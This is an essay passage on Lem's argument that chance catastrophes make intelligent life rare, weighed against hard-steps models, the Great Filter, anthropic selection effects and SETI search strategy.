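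In 1982, a year before Lem's essay, the palaeontologist Dale Russell and the model-maker Ron Séguin proposed a famous thought experiment about what dinosaurs might have become had they survived another 66 million years. They started from *Stenonychosaurus*, a small two-legged predator with grasping hands, forward-facing eyes and a large brain for a dinosaur. They supposed that its descendants' brains kept growing and worked out how the body might change to carry them. The result was the "dinosauroid", an upright, tailless, big-headed creature with three fingers on each hand. Critics have objected ever since that it looks suspiciously human. An intelligent dinosaur could just as well have kept its tail and horizontal back. More importantly, Russell and Séguin assumed the growth in brain size, which is the point in dispute.

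Birds are better evidence, since they are living dinosaurs. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools in the wild. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. In 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues reported that birds and mammals form similar sensory circuits in the forebrain from different cells and through different developmental routes. The dinosaur lineage could therefore produce clever animals with its own brain architecture.

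The evidence from birds is limited in two ways. The groups that include crows and parrots diversified mostly after the impact, so they too may have benefited from it. Making a hooked twig is also far simpler than building a radio telescope. Charles Lineweaver has raised a related objection to convergence in general. Australia, South America and Madagascar were largely cut off from the other continents for tens of millions of years, which makes them something like separate replays of evolution, and none of them produced a technological species. Moynihan mentions a discussion in 1959 at which someone asked why man had evolved from primates and not from kangaroos. That would be hard to answer if human-like intelligence were a general goal of evolution, but it is easy if such intelligence is a peculiarity of one lineage.

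The evidence does not settle the claim about intelligence on Earth. Lineweaver's replays are few and short, but so far technology has appeared once, and tool use and problem-solving many times.

### Carter's hard steps

In the same year as Lem's essay, the physicist Brandon Carter reached a similar conclusion about other civilizations without appealing to catastrophes. He noticed that humans took about half of the Sun's 10-billion-year lifetime to appear. It is odd that the two times are so close, because evolution on Earth and nuclear burning in the Sun seem unrelated. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a young Earth. If it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, the match is a coincidence. Carter preferred the remaining possibility, that it usually takes far longer. Most planets then never produce intelligence, and the few that do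 probably produce it rather late in the time available.

Carter traced the delay to hard steps, evolutionary transitions so unlikely that on most suitable planets they would not happen while the planet stays habitable. Suppose a planet is habitable for 6 billion years and intelligence requires three hard steps in order, each with an average wait of 60 billion years. Only about one planet in 6,500 completes all three. On those lucky planets, the average time of step m out of n is approximately:

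t_m = m × t_h / (n + 1)

Here t_h is the habitable lifetime. The three steps therefore come at about 1.5, 3 and 4.5 billion years, and the last is close to Earth's age when humans appeared. If the average wait for each step is 600 billion years instead, the dates hardly change, but only about one planet in six million completes all three steps in time. The timing is therefore some evidence of how many hard steps there were, but we cannot use it to work out how rare intelligence is.

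Carter proposed one or two steps. Later researchers found that the Earth will probably become uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, long before the Sun burns out. That puts us nearer the end of the habitable period and allows more steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) does not include the extinction of the dinosaurs among the most popular candidates, which it lists as the origins of life, of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, of complex cells, of animals and of humans.

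Mills and colleagues doubt that any of the five was hard. The main reason to think they were hard is that each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for that. The first lineage to succeed may have filled the niche and shut out later ones, or earlier attempts may have died out without trace. They give the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba that acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestor of plants and algae had done something similar. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

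Mills and colleagues also answer Carter's question about why humans evolved so late. The environment may not have been suitable any earlier. They estimate that people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably held that much only for the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the Earth's history. On this view, intelligence could be a fairly probable result of a slow planetary process. They claim to have a testable alternative to Carter's explanation, but not to have refuted it.

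Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts the delays but keeps some of the hard steps. If the environment delayed evolution by a total of 1.5 billion years, the best-fitting number of hard steps for the Earth falls from four to between two and three. Watson's preferred candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and probably complex cells, followed by humans. Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly not find oxygen-rich living planets, while Mills and colleagues expect them to be common among Earth-like planets that are old enough.

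The oxygen explanation leaves a gap that matters for Lem's premise, because it accounts for the first 91% of the Earth's history but not for the 400 million years since. Dinosaurs lived for well over 100 million of those years, apparently with enough oxygen, without developing technology. Watson considers the origin of humans unlikely for much the same reason. Mills and colleagues reply that most components of human intelligence exist in other animals, and that our ancestors may have driven close competitors to extinction. This makes us less unusual among recent primates, but it doesn't explain the long wait before primates.

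### Opening a niche is not a hard step

An asteroid can matter a great deal without being a hard step. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, started with a basic model in which a hard step takes on average a thousand times the planet's habitable lifetime. They then added evolutionary dead ends, in which established species occupy a niche and block the next step, and catastrophes that clear the niche. In the runs they show, catastrophes come once or ten times per habitable lifetime. If catastrophes are much more frequent than dead ends, the dead ends have little effect.

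Large impacts are frequent by that standard. Kaiho and Oshima estimated that only 13% of asteroids like the one at Chicxulub would hit the right sort of rock. If, for illustration, such an asteroid arrives every 100 million years on average, a suitable impact would come about every 770 million years. Had the one 66 million years ago missed, the chance of another within the next billion years would still have been nearly three in four, even without counting mass extinctions caused by volcanoes. Dinosaurs probably owed much of their dominance to a volcanic extinction 201 million years ago. A later impact would not have produced humans, but it would have given some other group an opening.

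Lem's emphasis on the right time and place is still partly justified, because a catastrophe has to remove the incumbents and spare their possible successors. In the model, one that hits both can undo progress as well as make room for it. Watson similarly suggests that the extreme ice ages before the first large animals may have encouraged complex life, provided they did not kill all of it. The extinction at the end of the Permian period, 252 million years ago, set back our own ancestors. It devastated the group that included the ancestors of mammals, which had been the leading large land animals, and the reptile line that led to dinosaurs took over much of their role.

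## Do chance catastrophes explain the silence?

The Sun's birthplace, its route through the Galaxy and the asteroid at Chicxulub probably all affected who is here now. But Lem can conclude that the Galaxy is mostly empty only if premise 4 means both that histories like ours are rare and that few other histories produce a civilization.

### Roulette and natural law

According to the New York Times review on Lem.pl, Lem's argument that chance governs the universe runs from the roulette tables of Monte Carlo to the corotation circle. Roulette illustrates the idea that natural laws work through random events. Nobody can predict the next spin of a fair wheel with 37 pockets, but in a million spins the ball will land on seven about 27,000 times, give or take a few hundred, so the casino can plan its income. Similarly, the laws of physics may set how often stars explode in a spiral arm without determining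 which young star has an explosion nearby.

Chance in this sense is part of how the laws operate, and it fits Lem's other work. Jarzębski (2006), in *Modele ewolucji u Lema* ("Models of Evolution in Lem"), finds evolution throughout Lem's fiction, from the formation of planets to the history of knowledge.

But roulette also exposes the weakness of premise 4. Ten spins produce a sequence of ten numbers, and the chance of that exact sequence was about one in 4.8 quadrillion. The same is true of any other sequence, so the long odds mean nothing until somebody says which sequences would have won. For a planet, the chance of intelligence is:

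P(I) = Σ P(h) × P(I | h)

Here h is one possible history, P(h) is its probability, P(I | h) is the chance that it leads to intelligence, and the sum covers all histories. Knowing that P(h) is tiny for the Earth's history is not enough to work out this sum. Suppose there are a trillion equally likely histories and a tenth of them lead to intelligence. Each planet with intelligent life would then have a history that had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening, yet one planet in ten would have intelligent life.

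### Kouska's third planet

Professor Kouska's calculation has the same flaw, and he explains part of it himself. In Lem's review, Kouska puts the chance of his own birth at one in 100,000 when his parents were in their marriage bed, one in a billion during the siege of Przemyśl a few years earlier, and one in a trillion in 1900. Anyone's birth can be made as improbable as one likes by starting the calculation early enough. Likewise, the odds against our history on Earth were much longer before the Sun formed than on the day before the asteroid struck, so the phrase "wildly unlikely" in Kirkus Reviews has no definite value without a starting date.

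Kouska also makes an exception for the Earth, which matters more for the 1983 essay. A billion years before the Earth formed, he says, an astrophysicist could have predicted that the Sun would have a third planet. That planet would still have been "an Earth" if it had been heavier or had two small moons, whereas a different baby born to Kouska's parents would not have been Kouska.

SETI is looking for any intelligence with a transmitter, not for humans in particular, and many different histories might produce one. Lem's argument requires that very few do. Evidence about convergent evolution and hard evolutionary steps bears on whether that is true, but adding another accident to the list of those that led to humans does not.

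In the review, a rival named Vrchlicka replies to Kouska in *Agricultural News*. Vrchlicka thinks the calculation conceals a "metaphysical wonderment at existence", a question about why I am me that physics cannot answer. Some of the appeal of "The World as Cataclysm" may come from the same wonderment. Kouska complains that the losing tickets in the lottery of birth are invisible, because people who were never born leave no trace. Lifeless planets do exist, however, and astronomers can in principle count them.

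Long lists of requirements can also mislead by treating connected conditions as separate. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, discusses the "Rare Earth" hypothesis of Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee, who argued in 2000 that microbes are common in the Galaxy but complex life needs an exceptional combination of conditions, including a giant planet like Jupiter to deflect comets. Jonathan Horner and Barrie Jones later simulated this and found that such planets often increase the number of impacts. Ćirković objects that people imagine removing Jupiter while everything else stays the same, although the Earth formed in a system that included it. Lem's list has the same problem, because its odds can be multiplied only if each item was necessary and each probability takes account of the items before it.

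### How much violence is best?

A toy model can separate Lem's two claims, that destruction helps and that intelligence is rare. It is purely an illustration, with invented numbers, and comes neither from Lem nor from the scientific literature. Suppose that intelligence needs at least one catastrophe that opens a niche and no catastrophe that sterilises the planet. If both kinds strike at random, at constant average rates and independently of each other, the chance of success is:

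P = e^(−sT) × (1 − e^(−oT))

T is the time available, s is the rate of sterilising events and o is the rate of events that open niches. This example assumes that T is 4 billion years and that both rates rise in proportion to the general level of violence, v, so that s = 0.1v and o = 0.4v per billion years.

| Violence (v) | Chance of no sterilising event | Chance of at least one opening | P |
|---|---|---|---|
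| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.20 | Over 0.99 | 0.20 |

The best level is close to v = 1. In a very quiet neighbourhood the incumbents are likely to stay in place, and in a very violent one nothing survives to replace them. This supports "creation through destruction", but not the claim that intelligence is rare, because even the worst row gives one planet in five. If intelligence needed three openings instead of one, P at v = 1 would still be about 0.15.

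Sterilising events could make intelligence extremely rare if they were frequent enough. They would have to strike a typical planet about once every 190 million years to bring P down to one in a billion, and that rate seems far too high. David Sloan, Rafael Alves Batista and Abraham Loeb estimated in 2017 that killing the hardiest small animals would require boiling the oceans, and that a supernova would have to be within about 0.14 light years to do that. The nearest star to the Sun is about 30 times farther away. Lesser disasters could still ruin a planet for large animals, and nobody knows how often they set evolution back by a billion years. But on present evidence, catastrophes probably don't make civilizations rare by themselves. Something else, such as a hard step, would have to account for most of the rarity.

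### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson developed a way to organise such claims in "The Great Filter – Are We Almost Past It?", an essay first circulated in 1996 and finished in 1998. The Great Filter is whatever makes dead matter very unlikely to give rise to a civilization visible across space. Hanson listed nine stages: a suitable star system, the first self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with large brains, our present state, and expansion through space. Since nobody seems to have reached the last stage, at least one transition must be very hard, or several fairly hard.

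We cannot tell from the silence alone which transition is the hard one. If the early transitions are easy, the hard one is probably still ahead of us, and something usually stops civilizations at about our level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore argued in 2008 that finding fossils on Mars would be bad news. If life had arisen independently on two planets of one system, its origin could hardly be the hard transition, and the more advanced the fossils were, the more transitions we could rule out.

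Lem's accidents mostly affect two steps on Hanson's list: the formation of a suitable star system, which comes at the beginning, and the arrival of large-brained animals. We have already passed both steps, so if these accidents account for the silence, Lem's essay is good news about our future.

Asteroids still hit planets and stars still explode, however. Ćirković argues that if natural hazards are the main reason for the silence, they must be more frequent than the Earth's past suggests, we have survived so far by luck, and our prospects are "statistically bleak". I think this confuses the time intelligence takes to evolve with the time a civilization needs to settle the Galaxy. At the very high rate in the model above, one sterilising event every 190 million years, almost no planet would stay alive for 4 billion years. Ćirković's own range for settling the Galaxy is 1 million to 100 million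 years. A civilization that took 1 million years would face only about a 0.5% chance of such an event, so the hazard would hardly slow it down, though the risk rises to about 40% over 100 million years.

People debating these questions read Lem's essay. On 6 January 1999, Wilken summarized it on the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed the long-term future of technology, and asked how the argument had "stood the test of time". Wilken was most interested in how it contradicts the belief that we live around an average star in an average place. Hanson had finished his essay on the Great Filter a few months earlier. The post is evidence that the two arguments had readers in the same circle, but there is no evidence that Hanson took anything from Lem.

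### Is our survival evidence?

Nothing has sterilised the Earth for at least 3.5 billion years, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if something had. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because people can study their planet's past only if it allowed them to exist. In 2010 Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow".

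Suppose that a certain catastrophe strikes a planet with probability P, and that a planet it strikes still goes on to produce observers with probability Q. If every other planet produces them, the share of inhabited planets with this catastrophe in their past is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, half of all planets suffered the catastrophe, but observers who took their own histories as a fair sample would put the figure at about 9%. The effect is strongest for the worst disasters, which matter most to Lem's claim about rarity.

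The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued against this conclusion in "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow" (2024). The basic objection is that the shadow argument leaves out the evidence of our own survival. If sterilising events happen at a rate of 0.1 per billion years, a planet has a 67% chance of lasting 4 billion years without one. At a rate of 5 per billion years, the chance is about two in a billion. Our survival therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of roughly 300 million.

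A defender of the anthropic shadow can answer that in a large enough universe some planets would survive even at the higher rate, and their inhabitants would be as impressed by their record as we are by ours. The disagreement, which philosophers have not settled, is therefore about whether we have learned that observers exist somewhere, which is likely at either rate if there are enough planets, or that this particular planet produced them.

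Evidence from beyond Earth can avoid some of the problem. The Moon preserves a record of impacts at our distance from the Sun, including any that would have prevented our existence had they hit Earth. Ćirković also cites the nearby star Tau Ceti. Astronomers estimated from the dust around it that colliding bodies up to 10 km across have a total mass of about 1.2 Earths, compared with 0.1 for the belt beyond Neptune in our own system. Any Earth-like planet there is probably bombarded much more heavily than Earth. One star is a tiny sample, but more such measurements could show whether the Solar System is unusually calm.

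### Catastrophes as grounds for optimism

In *Cosmic Irony*, Ćirković agrees with Lem that mass extinctions create as well as destroy, and doubts that intelligence would have appeared on Earth by now without the one 66 million years ago. But he is much more hopeful about SETI. He builds on a 1999 proposal by the astrophysicist James Annis that gamma-ray bursts used to wipe out complex life across much of the Galaxy. Ćirković cites one estimate that a single burst could threaten complex life up to 14 kpc away, farther than the Sun is from the galactic centre.

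Bursts have become less common over time. If their rate falls by a factor of e every billion years, roughly the pace Ćirković gives, they were about 100 times as frequent when the Sun formed as they are now. Early in the Galaxy's history, each burst would have sent evolution back towards simple life before intelligence could appear. Eventually the gaps between bursts grew long enough for intelligent species to begin appearing on many planets within the same period. Ćirković calls this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. On this account, we hear nothing because nobody had a long head start, and there may be many civilizations of roughly our age.

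Lem and Ćirković differ mainly because Lem has in mind local catastrophes, such as an asteroid hitting one planet, while Ćirković has in mind catastrophes that many planets share. If every planet has its own run of accidents, some will have been lucky early, and a single civilization a billion years ahead of us would have had plenty of time to spread. Local accidents can therefore explain the silence only by making civilizations very few, as Lem says, or by ending them all, which would take an unlikely coincidence. A disaster that covers most of the Galaxy can explain the silence by delaying civilizations on many planets at once.

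The delay theory has a serious weakness, because a real reset would take something far worse than a mass extinction. Ćirković mentions a suggestion that a burst caused the extinction at the end of the Ordovician period, about 445 million years ago. If so, the example counts against the theory, because animals recovered within some millions of years and humans eventually evolved from them. Ćirković also accepts that the theory puts us in a rather special period of galactic history, just as the change is happening, whereas Lem's account puts us in a special location.

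### Does the silence need an explanation?

The silence may not be so surprising in the first place. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that it seems paradoxical because people put single best guesses into the Drake equation when they should use ranges.

The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" has nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor takes its average value of 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and the chance of having none is negligible. But if each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty in about 21% of cases, because several low factors together can be enough to empty it. The average is still 100 because a few draws produce very crowded galaxies.

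When Sandberg and colleagues used ranges meant to reflect scientific uncertainty, they estimated a 53% to 99.6% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 39% to 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Much of the uncertainty comes from the origin of life, because estimates of how often it happens differ by many orders of magnitude.

This supports Lem's conclusion but weakens his argument for it, because an empty or nearly empty Galaxy becomes quite likely for reasons that have little to do with catastrophes. According to a reader's review on LibraryThing, Lem also stresses how poorly we understand the variables and wants to separate measurable risk from plain uncertainty. If the review is right, the two views partly overlap. Even so, saying that we can't rule out civilizations being few is a weaker claim than saying that they are few.

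James Fodor argued in 2020 that the result depends heavily on an extremely wide and poorly justified range for the origin of life. Lukas Finnveden had already shown in 2019 that it also depends heavily on whether our own survival counts as evidence. If our existence does count, it favours theories on which planets like ours often produce observers, and the probability that we are alone falls a great deal. The same assumption that removes the anthropic shadow therefore makes the Galaxy look more crowded. Lem can't easily treat survival on Earth as evidence that sterilising disasters are infrequent without also counting it against the view that intelligence needed a freakish history.

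### Where to point the telescopes

Lem wants searches to favour stars with a location and history like the Sun's. According to the LibraryThing reviewer, he also wants to avoid wasting time on the Galaxy's core and fringes. Ćirković would favour the outer, quieter part of the galactic habitable zone, though he says a proper ranking must also allow for heavy elements and spiral-arm crossings.

Location hardly matters for nearby stars. A signal weakens with the square of the distance, so searches of individual stars have mostly concentrated on close ones. A star 300 light years away is at most about 1% nearer to or farther from the galactic centre than we are, so nearly all the stars on search lists already pass Lem's test. For distant stars, there's a good argument for doing the reverse of what Lem recommends. Vishal Gajjar and colleagues searched towards the galactic centre in a survey published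 in 2021, because that line of sight contains more potentially habitable systems than any other. Even if each star there is less promising, a telescope can observe a huge number of them at once.

A star's history is a more useful guide for a search than its location, as long as astronomers use it to rank stars and not to exclude them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of stars have a past like the Sun's and that each of them is three times as likely as any other star to have a civilization. Searching those stars first would triple the chance of success per star. But they would have only about 3% of all civilizations, so a search that stopped there would miss nearly all of them.

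According to Ćirković, Lem described the puzzle as the "absence of cosmic miracles", meaning that we see no engineering on the scale of stars and hear no messages. Ćirković thinks astronomers should look for such engineering, for example by its waste heat in infrared light. They can survey the whole sky for it without a target list, so they don't have to decide beforehand which histories are promising.

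A search that included stars with pasts very different from the Sun's would also be a better test of Lem's theory. If astronomers searched only stars with a past like the Sun's and found a civilization, they would learn that such a past can lead to intelligence, which we already know, but not whether intelligence requires it.
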